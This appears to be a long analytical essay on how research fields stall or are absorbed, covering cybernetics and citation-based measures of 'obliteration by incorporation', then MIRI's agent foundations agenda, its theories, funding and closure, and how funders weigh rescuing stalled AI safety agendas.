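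*Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (2025) uses new journals as the sign of a new field. Its list for the 1970s includes systems research, a close relative of cybernetics. In the same decade, the American Society for Cybernetics lost its journal, and von Foerster's laboratory, the leading American one for such work, ran out of money and closed. Publishers can start journals about systems while a particular community falls apart, so someone who had only the list of journals would see growth in the 1970s and miss these losses.

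Counting papers by name can also make an active method look abandoned or an old field look new. *BackTrend* found that certain training methods almost disappeared in 2024 from papers about one type of neural network, because researchers had moved them to a newer type. Coccia dated the microbiome field to 2002, when the word first appeared in his database, although biologists had studied gut bacteria for more than a century.

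Counts of papers are least useful for explaining why a field declined. Polywater research collapsed because the claim was wrong, American stem-cell research fell short because of a funding restriction, and perceptron researchers left mainly because of a technical obstacle. A graph of papers would show a drop in each case, but not the reason for it. The dates can still rule out causes that came after the decline began. The decline probably began earlier than the drop in the graph, since papers often appear a year or more after the work.

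## How to tell absorption from failure

A falling count of papers can mean that researchers gave up on a field's ideas, or that so many people adopted them that nobody needs the field's name any more. The sociologist Robert Merton called the second possibility "obliteration by incorporation". An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, and in time few of them know where it came from. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. Merton considered this the highest form of acknowledgement (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023, *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*).

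Absorption is also a comforting explanation for neglect. Merton suggested that it explained why people paid so little attention to his early work on focus groups. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, checked who had cited that work and found that the pattern didn't fit absorption. It looked more like a forgotten source that researchers later came back to. So members of a small field who say that everyone has absorbed their ideas need evidence beyond the missing citations.

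### Counting the missing citations

The usual method is to choose a phrase that points to one source, find the papers that use it, and count how many don't cite the source. The information scientist Katherine McCain has done this for several ideas. In *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation* (2011) she studied almost 5,300 records of publications on the Nash equilibrium, a state of a game in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the last decade she covered, between 60% and 70% of each year's references to the idea used the phrase without citing John Nash.

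The measured rate of obliteration, meaning use of an idea without a citation, depends heavily on what counts as a citation. In *Mining full‐text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation* (2015), McCain looked at "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's idea that people make decisions with limited information and time. Of every 100 economics articles that used the phrase, about 18 cited Simon, 39 cited only somebody else and 43 cited nobody. The rate is therefore 82% if only a reference to Simon counts, and 43% if any reference does.

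It also depends on where the researcher looks. In *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database* (2014), McCain found that more than 90% of the articles about bounded rationality would not have turned up in a search of database records, because the phrase appeared only in the full text. Her study of "evolutionarily stable strategies", *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012), found an upward trend in obliteration when she used the records but no clear trend when she read the sentences containing the phrase. (The idea comes from Maynard Smith, the critic of artificial life.)

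Meng and colleagues automated the search. Their software went through the full text of about 700,000 physics papers and kept a phrase only if at least 95% of its uses belonged to one topic. "Quantum discord" qualified, with 1,916 of its 1,919 uses in one topic. They found 343 topics with hidden citations, their term for papers that use the phrase but don't cite a founding paper. On average, a founding paper had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, but the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. They warn that the figures for single papers are provisional.

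They also found that the more often physicists mentioned a topic, the less likely they were to cite its source. Some of that link is probably arithmetic, because the citation rate is calculated by dividing by the number of mentions.

These methods work for a single famous idea with a distinctive name. "Quantum mechanics" and "feedback" are too general to point to any one paper. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that their data may miss narrow or outdated topics, and most failed fields are one or the other. If both the citations and the phrase have disappeared, we can't tell from the counts whether people dropped the idea or renamed it.

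### Five checks

Anyone can ask these questions about a field without a database, though some of the answers take a historian's work:

1. Do people elsewhere use its methods? The procedure matters more than the name. A chain of people or citations back to the field makes the case much stronger, since two groups can invent the same procedure independently.
2. Where did its people and students go? Researchers who move to a neighbouring department usually take their methods with them. If they left research altogether, other fields had less chance to absorb anything.
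3. Do people still cite it? Citations from outsiders mean more than citations from the remaining members. A lack of citations is ambiguous, for Merton's reason.
4. Does anyone still work on its central questions? This is easy to miss if the questions have new names.
5. Did anyone have to rediscover its results? If so, the results were worth having, but they hadn't reached the people who needed them.

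The table applies the checks to the five stalled fields. The confidence levels are judgements, and a question mark means the evidence is thin.

| Field | Methods used elsewhere | People | Citations | Central questions | Rediscovery | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Yes, in control engineering, computing and neuroscience | Mostly stayed in their home disciplines | Rare in complexity research | Parts survive, few people study the whole | Probably | Methods absorbed, unifying question mostly abandoned | High on methods, medium on the question |
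| Perceptron research | Yes, in adaptive filters and later neural networks | Moved to antennas, robots and brain models | Yes (?) | Researchers found a way to train several layers | Partly | Stalled, then absorbed into a larger field | High |
| Molecular manufacturing | Hardly | Few ever joined | Mostly by supporters (?) | Yes, at one company | No known case | Stalled and mostly untested, not absorbed | Medium |
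| Artificial life | Some, in genetic programming and studies of evolution | Kept jobs in biology and computing, with a small society | Yes, in a small literature (?) | Yes, without an agreed measure | Possibly | Active but stalled, partly absorbed | Medium |
| Machine ethics | Hardly | A few moved to AI ethics, the rest unclear | Yes, often by critics (?) | Yes, among people who test language models | Possibly (?) | Methods abandoned, question taken up by others | Medium on methods, low on the rest |

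Molecular manufacturing is the reverse of obliteration by incorporation because its name spread without the idea. A search for "nanotechnology" would therefore wrongly suggest that the field succeeded. DNA nanotechnology has a similar aim, but Seeman started from his own method, so its success is not evidence that anyone absorbed Drexler's method.

Machine ethics is the hardest case to judge. Preference learning resembles the Andersons' MedEthEx, but there is no sign that its inventors got the idea from MedEthEx. People are again asking whether a machine can respond to moral considerations, but most of them were never machine ethicists.

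In his 2015 paper *Cybernetics*, Umpleby writes that most authors in cybernetics journals used to be American, but most now come from European countries or China. Someone who looked only at the United States would mistake some of this shift for a disappearance.

A verdict can also go out of date. Someone applying the same checks in 1975 would have found that telephone equipment used Widrow's learning rule and that hardly anyone was trying to train networks with several layers. They would reasonably have concluded that engineers had absorbed the method and that the question of how to train several layers had no future, but researchers answered it in 1986. The verdict on cybernetics could change in the same way.

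### Methods absorbed, question abandoned

Cybernetics is a clear case of a field whose methods and central question had different fates. In *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) say that control engineering and information theory became independent disciplines, while cybernetics also studied organisms and societies, "which set their own goals". An engineer who designs a thermostat chooses the temperature it maintains, but a cyberneticist also asks how a living body comes to have a temperature that it maintains, and whether one theory can explain both.

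Engineers could take over the mathematics of feedback from cybernetics, and neuroscientists took over other parts of the field. The draft note *Cybernetics* gives the example of *Spikes*, a book about how nerve cells encode information. It would once have counted as a masterwork of biological cybernetics, but now it is "just good neuroscience", with some tools borrowed from information theory and engineering.

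Complexity research, which studies how many interacting parts produce organised behaviour, took over a different part of cybernetics. It grew up around the Santa Fe Institute from the 1980s and included much of artificial life. Heylighen and Joslyn think it inherited the ambition to model systems across disciplines but has largely ignored goals and control. If they are right, control engineers continued the work on control, but few people combined it with modelling across disciplines, the combination that had defined cybernetics.

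Like Whitaker, they suspect that success caused the decline, and add that the offshoots drew money, enthusiasm and people away from the broader field. They note that general systems theory, a related movement that sought principles common to all systems, ended up in much the same position. That comparison supports their explanation, but it would fit equally well if both theories had been too general to be useful.

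### Is absorption a success?

On one view, absorption is a good outcome for a field, since research is meant to produce knowledge, not departments. Someone can build a good controller without having heard of the Macy conferences. In *Requisite Complexity*, James Crutchfield of the Santa Fe Institute goes further and argues that today's complexity research can be seen as "a revival and extension of Norbert Wiener's cybernetics". He is writing about a 1970 paper in which Ashby and Roger Conant, a graduate of von Foerster's laboratory, argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

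The opposing view is that a field's parts survive but the question that joined them is lost, and that people then waste effort reinventing results. Umpleby says key ideas tend to be reinvented when there are no degree programmes. His example is complexity research at Santa Fe, whose writers "rarely refer to the work in cybernetics and systems theory". Heylighen had already complained in *Relation to other disciplines* (1993) that few people in the new sciences of complexity seemed to know that Wiener, Ashby, von Neumann and von Foerster had studied self-organisation and adaptive systems decades earlier. He added that some popular books gave the false impression that such work only started in earnest at Santa Fe.

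Umpleby's complaint about references is less true now than when he made it in 2008. The institute has since published an anthology of 88 works from 1922 to 2000, described in Complexity Digest's *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* (2024). It includes Conant and Ashby's paper and the 1943 paper on purposeful behaviour, which the historian Andrew Pickering introduces in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. But the anthology is retrospective and came out some 40 years after the institute began, so it doesn't show that anyone there had read Ashby in 1990.

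Umpleby and Heylighen are both committed to cybernetics, so agreement from a complexity researcher carries more weight. Stuart Kauffman, one of the best known, co-wrote *Systems Science, Cybernetics, and Complexity* (2021) with Gary Metcalf. They say that scientific disciplines have incorporated all three fields, though current generations have forgotten much of the history.

However, people can forget a field's history without losing its results. Physicists who have never read Einstein's 1915 paper still know his theory. To show a loss, the critics need cases in which people lacked a result that cyberneticians already had. Heylighen and Joslyn offer neural networks, the importance of autonomous interaction in robotics, and positive feedback in economics as examples.

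Neural networks are a weak example of reinvention. A few groups worked on them throughout the 1970s, and the revival needed a training method that the cyberneticians of the 1940s didn't have. Heylighen and Joslyn also date one of the rebirths to the late 1960s, when most perceptron researchers had already left. They mention robotics and economics only in passing and don't show which earlier results researchers in those fields had missed. Reinvention is plausible, but nobody has shown how much effort it wasted.

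There may also have been less to lose than the critics think. The draft note argues that communication and control work differently in animals, machines and societies, and that the similarities hardly go beyond general ideas such as feedback. According to a post on the blog network Science 2.0, the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell also thinks that cybernetics, general systems theory and complexity research found intriguing analogies but no rigorous theory that explains or predicts how such systems behave. If so, complexity researchers tried to answer the unifying question again, with better computers, and got stuck too.

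That argument doesn't prove that absorption went well. The draft note assumed that ideas such as the need for a working feedback channel were commonly used wherever they were useful. In 2021 its writer added that this had been "overly optimistic".

### What would settle it

Researchers could test whether complexity research inherited its ideas or reinvented them by tracing the references in papers on self-organisation from the 1980s and 1990s back to Ashby and von Foerster. Meng and colleagues did similar tracing for hidden citations. In three of the four topics they examined closely, about 60% of hidden citations came with a reference to another paper that cited a founding paper, whereas a reference picked at random almost never cited one. For self-organisation, a share near 60% would mean that the ideas had arrived through intermediaries, and a share near zero would suggest independent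 invention. The main obstacle is that publishers restrict access to the full text of older papers.

For each case of reinvention, a historian could then estimate how much time the field lost. Back-propagation, for instance, was neglected between 1974 and 1986. Earlier attention would have saved time, but probably less than 12 years, because on Sejnowski's estimate of how fast computing became cheaper, a calculation in 1974 cost about 250 times as much as in 1986.

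Neither test can show whether the unifying question was worth keeping. To show that it was, its defenders need a result about goal-directed systems in general that gives specialists in at least two disciplines a correct prediction they couldn't have made with their own tools. Conant and Ashby's paper is a good candidate because its claim covers any regulator, whether a thermostat, a cell or a government. If biologists and engineers have each learned something new from it, abandoning the question was a real loss. If they have only found it a neat description of what they already knew, the disciplines took most of what was useful.

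## Whether agent foundations research stalled

Agent foundations differs from the earlier cases because people are still working on it. Nobody has written its history or opened its archives. The evidence consists of posts by insiders, yearly surveys that estimate how many people work on each alignment agenda, and the published results. Most of the insiders worked for or received money from one nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team, so the agenda lost its main employer, much as American cybernetics did when von Foerster's laboratory closed.

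### An agent inside its own world

Most theories of rational choice assume that an agent is separate from its world, much as a chess program is separate from the game it plays. The program receives a position and returns a move, and nothing on the board can alter the program.

Suppose a computer manages a building's electricity and has to forecast tomorrow's use. Its own calculations use electricity, so a more careful forecast changes the amount it is forecasting. It can't store a complete model of the building either, because the building contains the computer, so the model would have to contain itself. MIRI researchers call this situation embedded agency. *2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) describes embedded agents as systems that have no sharp boundary with their environment, are smaller than it, must reason about themselves, and may have parts that work against each other.

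Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then both at MIRI, divided the subject into four problems in "Embedded Agency" (2018):

- **Decision theory:** how an agent should compare its options when its choice is itself an event in the world it is reasoning about.
- **Embedded world-models:** how an agent can model a world larger than itself. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) put logical uncertainty, or doubt about facts that follow from what one already knows, under this heading.
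- **Robust delegation:** how an agent can trust a successor that is more capable than it is.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how an agent can keep its own parts from pursuing other goals.

"Embedded Agency" gives an example of why decision theory is harder for an embedded agent. The agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by proving statements about what will happen if its program takes each one. Suppose it will take the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that finds a proof of that statement will take the $5, which makes the statement true. The agent has made no logical error, but it has chosen badly. To avoid this, it needs another way to work out what would happen if it did something it won't do.

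### MIRI and the 2014 agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 under another name. According to MIRI's 2024 account of its strategy, it spent 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk, then turned to agent foundations in 2013. Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote its first technical agenda in 2014. In the introduction, partly reproduced in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, they claimed that theoretical work done at the time would make it easier to design aligned systems later.

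The agenda covered how highly reliable agents should reason and make decisions, how to design agents that tolerate their makers' errors, and how a machine could learn what to value. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the name at first covered all of MIRI's research. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, closer to machine learning, and cancelled it when two of its researchers left. People have since used "agent foundations" both for the 2014 problems and for any attempt to understand agency from first principles.

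Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. In his example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from infinity, and today a student can learn the answer from a textbook. He hoped that AI developers would one day have equally clear ideas about goals and optimisation, but he didn't expect the theory to give them an aligned machine directly.

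This aim makes progress hard for outsiders to judge. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

### Logical induction

Before anyone has calculated the trillionth digit of π, standard probability theory already requires certainty about whether it is even, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Someone with limited time would sensibly give a probability of 50%. "Logical Induction" (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, presented the first satisfying general theory of such probabilities.

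"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. New prices appear every day, while a program gradually proves and disproves statements. A trader is any procedure for buying and selling at those prices. It is efficient if a computer can run it in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited.

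Suppose half the digits of π are even, but the market always charges 60 cents for "this digit of π is even". A trader could sell one share for each new digit, receiving 60 cents each time and paying out $1 about half the time, for an average gain of 10 cents. By keeping its bets small compared with its funds, it could limit its losses while its profits grew without limit. Prices that meet the criterion can't allow this, so they must settle near 50 cents. The same argument applies to any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit.

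Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works through a list of all efficient traders, admits more of them each day, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost nothing. They proved that its probabilities converge, become consistent with one another, and often reflect a pattern among statements long before those statements are proved.

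The theory established that good reasoning under logical uncertainty is possible in principle, but the algorithm is far too slow for any real computer, and there is no useful bound on how long its probabilities can stay bad. It also gives an agent beliefs but no method for acting on them. Soares called it only a clue to why people say "probably" in mathematics.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000 in an open box. In a closed box it has put $1 million if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The average results are:

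- taking only the closed box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, still recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already filled them, so your choice can't change their contents, and taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking one.

Functional decision theory treats your choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has also worked through. Under this theory, you should choose the output that has the best results wherever the procedure runs, so you should take only the closed box. With these prizes, taking one box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

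An older rival, evidential decision theory, also recommends taking one box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there. It disagrees with functional decision theory when a choice is evidence of something but no copy of the decision is involved. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An evidential theorist may avoid smoking because it would be evidence of having the gene. Under functional decision theory, someone who enjoys smoking can smoke, because the gene doesn't run their decision procedure.

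Newcomb's problem is more realistic for software than for people, because someone can copy a program, read its code or run it in advance. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two copies of a program playing against each other will make the same choice, and functional decision theory therefore recommends cooperating.

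The main gap is in the definition, which requires an agent that will output "one box" to work out what would follow if the same procedure had output "two boxes", even though that output is mathematically impossible. The same problem arises with the $5 and $10 notes. Yudkowsky and Soares drew a diagram by hand for each of their examples and acknowledged that they had no general method.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, made two other objections in 2019. He doubted that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes carry out the same procedure. He also imagined a person who must take one of two boxes. One visibly contains a bomb, and the other costs $100. A nearly perfect predictor put the bomb there because it foresaw that the person would take the $100 box. Functional decision theory tells the person to take the box with the bomb. Its defenders reply that people who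 follow this policy almost never find a bomb. The reply is correct about the policy in general, but few people who could see the bomb would find it persuasive.

### What MIRI gave up, and when

No single failed result led MIRI to stop agent foundations research. The order of its decisions is easy to confuse, partly because "agent foundations" has a broad and a narrow sense.

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. The new work involved writing software to test ideas and looking for a way to build powerful AI on foundations other than gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Soares thought this work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. He said that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician.

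In November 2018 Soares explained that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish. One reason was that a better theory of optimisation might help people build powerful AI before anyone could align it. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private, and Soares didn't think half-formed ideas were much use to others. He expected substantial drawbacks, because it would be harder to attract and assess newcomers, get outside criticism, and show donors what they were paying for.

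Agent foundations stayed in public view, since "Embedded Agency" came out at about the same time as MIRI's nondisclosure policy. But the policy covered most of MIRI's other research too, so a count of its papers after 2018 would understate its output. The policy also cut the agenda off from outsiders who could have taken it up, and Kang and colleagues found that narrow uptake was a warning sign in biomedicine.

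MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) is the source of the claim that its research failed. Soares wrote there that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to focus on it. He meant the private research begun in 2017. MIRI staff confirmed at the time that they were not scaling back agent foundations in the narrow sense. The same update presented new public results from that side of MIRI's work:

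- Garrabrant's Cartesian frames don't assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. MIRI called them a successor to the "cybernetic agent model", in which the two exchange signals through a fixed channel.
- Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with an agent whose list of hypotheses doesn't include the truth. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent keeps a whole set of them and prepares for the worst one in the set.

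The failure is still some evidence against agent foundations. In 2018 Soares described the new work as attacking the same sort of problem from other angles, and as unlikely to appeal to anyone unmoved by logical induction. It was the serious attempt to turn careful thought about agency into a different way of building AI. Soares couldn't tell whether the project failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. Outsiders can't tell either, since MIRI kept the work private.

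Lack of money doesn't explain these decisions. In 2020, MIRI spent just over $7.4 million and received about $6.4 million, $4.38 million of it from Open Philanthropy. It felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

MIRI made the 2024 change for a different reason. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put public communication and policy first because MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development. MIRI promised continued support for various technical research programmes, but the agent foundations team was gone within about three months. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) on 8 August that he had been unemployed for a little over a month. The decision had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he had not yet found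 a grant.

### Where the people and money went

The best headcounts come from yearly surveys of technical AI safety, which volunteers and consultants compile from public sources. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put "MIRI Agent Foundations" in its "graveyard" of inactive agendas and noted that some of the team were working on alignment elsewhere. The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has a separate entry for "tiling agents", the subject Demski works on, which is the question of how an agent can trust the agents it builds or later versions of itself.

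The table lists the surveys' entries closest to agent foundations. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, and the surveys often give only a range.

| Line of work | Leading name | Staff, 2024 | Announced funding, 2023–24 | Staff, 2025 | Outputs listed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy | 3 | $123,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Formal definitions of agents | Alex Altair | 2 | $60,000 | No figure | 10, in a general agent foundations entry |
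| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | John Wentworth | 1–10 | None listed | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Abram Demski | No entry | None listed | 1–10 | 4 |
| Causal models of agents | Tom Everitt | 1–10 | Some from Google DeepMind | No entry | None listed |
| Agents made of smaller agents | Jan Kulveit | 1–10 | None listed | No entry | None listed |
| Boundaries between agents | Chris Lakin | 0.5 | None listed | No entry | None listed |

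The 2024 figures add up to between 9 and 36 people, a range too wide to show whether the agenda grew after MIRI left it. By comparison, the 2025 survey lists 100 to 200 people working on a single branch of interpretability. A missing entry in the 2025 survey doesn't mean the work stopped, because the compilers rearranged their categories.

The surveys are rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, and they admit that they mostly miss early work that hasn't been written up. Such work is common in agent foundations. Some figures come from the people they describe. Altair, for example, commented on the 2024 survey that he would call his group "2, averaged throughout 2024". A commenter from another group said that the titles the 2025 edition listed for their group's work didn't exist, and suspected that a language model had made them up. The counts of outputs therefore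 need checking before use.

Kosoy's agenda shows the clearest continuity. She wants a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, and a definition of what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. Infra-Bayesianism is part of this agenda. The survey estimate of her group's size rose from two people in 2023 to three in 2024 and then stayed the same. MIRI was among her funders in 2023. Since then she has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported MIRI, and from two British government bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the AI Security Institute. The invention agency's support is indirect, since it pays for her work on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees.

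Other sources provide less funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants, backed Altair. The announced grants in the table total $183,000, while MIRI was spending over $7 million a year in 2020. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because much of MIRI's budget went to other research and many grants are never announced, but funding almost certainly still fell by a large amount.

Meetings have done better. ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, was held in Berkeley in August and September 2024, weeks after Demski lost his job, and again in August 2025. Its organisers invited more than a hundred researchers each time. A smaller conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2025 covered only agent foundations. ILIAD also covers theories of how neural networks learn, so its attendance is better evidence of interest in alignment theory in general than in agent foundations.

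### Why people disagree about it

Critics have long said that the research is corrected too little by evidence from real systems. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 after outside reviewers were unimpressed with its technical papers. In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the assumption that rationality has a simple, exact theory. He suggested that intelligence may be more like fitness in biology than momentum in physics. Fitness is a useful idea, but it depends on many details. If he is right, theorists could keep proving theorems about definitions that don't describe any real agent.

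Soares agreed that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction or functional decision theory, but said they aren't supposed to. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which few scientists needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had turned the ideas into equations. The comparison is weak because Faraday's notebooks recorded experiments, while MIRI's work was theoretical. A better reply is that mathematical results can persuade sceptics. One of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 was a very positive review of logical induction by a leading machine learning researcher.

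The critics' explanation, a lack of feedback, only partly fits the history. MIRI did try to get more feedback by testing ideas in software, and Soares said this research had largely failed. The pencil-and-paper work kept producing results. But outsiders can check only whether its theorems follow from its definitions. Researchers have no shared method for deciding which definition of an agent is better, and artificial life researchers have the same difficulty with open-ended evolution.

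Some supporters think the agenda has always been too small to judge. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) called MIRI the largest group working purely on existential risk from AI, but MIRI had set out to hire ten researchers in 2018 and 2019 and had grown by only two when it reported on its progress in 2018. Few people knew the right kind of mathematics and shared MIRI's taste in problems, and some of those who did were working on the private projects.

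The small size of agent foundations explains less of its slow progress than it seems to, since Seeman made his first DNA structures almost alone. The field has a comparable achievement in logical induction, and perhaps in infra-Bayesianism, but it lacks a series of results that each bring its main question closer to an answer. Nobody has a general account of what would happen if an agent made a choice it won't make, although MIRI has treated this as a central problem since 2014.

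People who organise the conferences and independent groups are more optimistic, and they have a point about variety. In 2016 a single office decided what most of the researchers worked on. Now several groups with different sponsors pursue different definitions of agency, so one decision can't end the whole agenda. Whether the field has grown depends on which work is included. Everitt's group at Google DeepMind studies agents with causal diagrams, a method that comes from statistics and computer science and owes little to MIRI. The agenda has reached a leading AI company if this work counts as agent foundations, but very few people still work on the 2014 problems.

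MIRI's own argument for closing its agent foundations team was that time was short. In 2020 its leaders wrote that alignment researchers work to a deadline, and that people whose work goes too slowly are "better off giving up" and trying something with a real chance. By 2024 they thought hardly any technical work could finish in time. This argument doesn't depend on whether the theory is good, so the closure is weak evidence that the team's ideas failed.

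Vladimir Nesov, a longtime contributor to the forum LessWrong, replied to such arguments in 2025 that unfinished research can still be useful, because if AI systems soon do much of the research themselves, they will probably start with the questions people have already made clear. Kosoy disagrees with part of the premise. She wrote in a note to the 2024 survey that she doesn't expect plain foundation models, such as language models trained only to predict text, to transform the world. Nesov's reply works only if people can trust AI systems with the research meant to make them trustworthy, though a person can check a proof without trusting its author.

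MIRI's policy goal also weakens its case for abandoning theory altogether. MIRI wants governments to halt frontier AI development for long enough that the world can find a realistic way forward. If they did, there would be enough time for slow research, and a few people who already knew the subject would be useful.

### Stall, absorption or survival

Agent foundations stalled in 2024 by the definition used for the other fields. Its largest team closed, its known funding shrank, and its main questions were still open. It may have started growing again since, but the survey ranges are too wide to tell.

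Other fields have absorbed little of agent foundations research. Philosophers argue about functional decision theory, and the *Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of it by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares in 2020, but that is only one result. There is no sign that AI developers use any of the theory under another name, as telephone engineers used Widrow's learning rule. Hardly anyone outside the agenda has taken up its questions either, unlike those of machine ethics.

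Agent foundations research has passed one test of critical mass, since research and meetings continued for more than a year after MIRI withdrew. This was a fairly easy test, because many of the researchers had been in the field for a decade and would probably have kept going for a while on savings and small grants. Training newcomers without a permanent employer is harder. Several of the private funders belong to the same social circles, so a change of opinion could affect all of them at once. The British government's funding is more independent, though officials can redirect it too.

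More exact headcounts would show whether new people are joining the field, and especially whether any of them never worked with MIRI's original staff. Whether the ideas are sound is a separate question, and the most relevant evidence that outsiders haven't seen is MIRI's private research from 2017 to 2020. If MIRI published what it tried to build and where each attempt failed, other researchers could judge whether the flaw lay in the theory or in how MIRI applied it.

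## When funders should rescue or wind down a stalling AI safety agenda

When MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, the researchers needed new salaries within weeks. A funder who gets an application then has to decide long before anyone knows whether the ideas were sound. The best evidence on such decisions is funders' own accounts of them in announcements, forum posts and interviews. But funders tend to leave out embarrassing reasons, and nobody can know what would have happened if they had decided the other way.

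### What the agenda lacks

Money pays for salaries and equipment, but an agenda can stall for want of something else.

| What is missing | Typical sign | What money can do | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Researchers know their next step and can't afford it | Solve the problem | American stem-cell research after 2001 |
| People | Posts stay empty | Train newcomers over several years | MIRI's hiring in 2018 |
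| A shared method | Groups can't compare their results | Pay people to look for one, without a guarantee | Open-ended evolution |
| An enabling tool | Calculations but no experiments | Build the tool, or keep a few people until it exists | Molecular manufacturing |
| A true central claim | Independent tests fail | Pay for a decisive test, then stop | Polywater |

Applicants will nearly always say they need money, so it helps to ask what they would do with twice the budget. Money is probably the problem if they describe an experiment they can't currently afford, but probably not if they would build a larger version of something that already fails.

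### The value of keeping an option open

A funder may still have a reason to support a group that can't make progress yet. Suppose a core group costs $1 million a year, and its agenda is stuck until someone invents a certain tool, which has a 5% chance of happening in any given year. If the group still exists when the tool arrives, its head start over newcomers is worth $30 million. Each year of support then has an expected gain of 0.05 × $30 million = $1.5 million, which is more than it costs, so the funder should keep paying.

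If the chance is 2%, the expected gain is $600,000 and the funder should stop. The break-even chance is 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an invention that precisely, so a funder will often not know whether an agenda is above or below break-even.

The answer also reverses if restarting the work later would be cheap. If newcomers could learn the subject in a few months from clear papers and working code, the old group's head start might be worth only $10 million.

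Paying one part-time researcher to maintain the code and answer questions is a cheaper option that can be better than either a rescue or a wind-down. It might cost $200,000 a year and preserve half of the head start.

| Situation | Yearly chance | Value of head start | Expected gain per year | Cost per year | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core group | 5% | $30m | $1.5m | $1m | +$0.5m |
| Core group, tool less likely | 2% | $30m | $0.6m | $1m | −$0.4m |
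| Core group, cheap restart | 5% | $10m | $0.5m | $1m | −$0.5m |
| One part-time researcher | 5% | $15m | $0.75m | $0.2m | +$0.55m |
| One part-time researcher, tool less likely | 2% | $15m | $0.3m | $0.2m | +$0.1m |

These sums make waiting look better than it is. They leave out the risk that the group won't be able to use the tool, and if the chance of that is even, the first row becomes a loss. They also count only the $1 million spent, though the same money might achieve more elsewhere. Even at 5% a year, there is a 36% chance that the tool won't arrive within 20 years, and many people in AI safety doubt they have that long. The sums also leave out anything useful the group discovers while it waits, which would count in favor of waiting.

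### The collapse of the Future Fund

Some agendas lose their funding for reasons unrelated to the research. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a charitable fund, the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million, and up to $1 billion, in its first year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. AI safety was one of its main interests. The fund reported committing about $132 million by the end of June. FTX collapsed that November and the fund's staff resigned. Fortune (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

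Other funders filled part of the gap. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety outside the AI companies, invited applications from people who had lost Future Fund money. But it also paused most new commitments in this area because the total money available had shrunk, and it raised its standards when it resumed in early 2023. Later that year Manifund, a small charity, used about $2 million to revive the Future Fund's practice of giving individuals a budget to hand out as grants. Some grantees also had to think about paying money back. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, said it would return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

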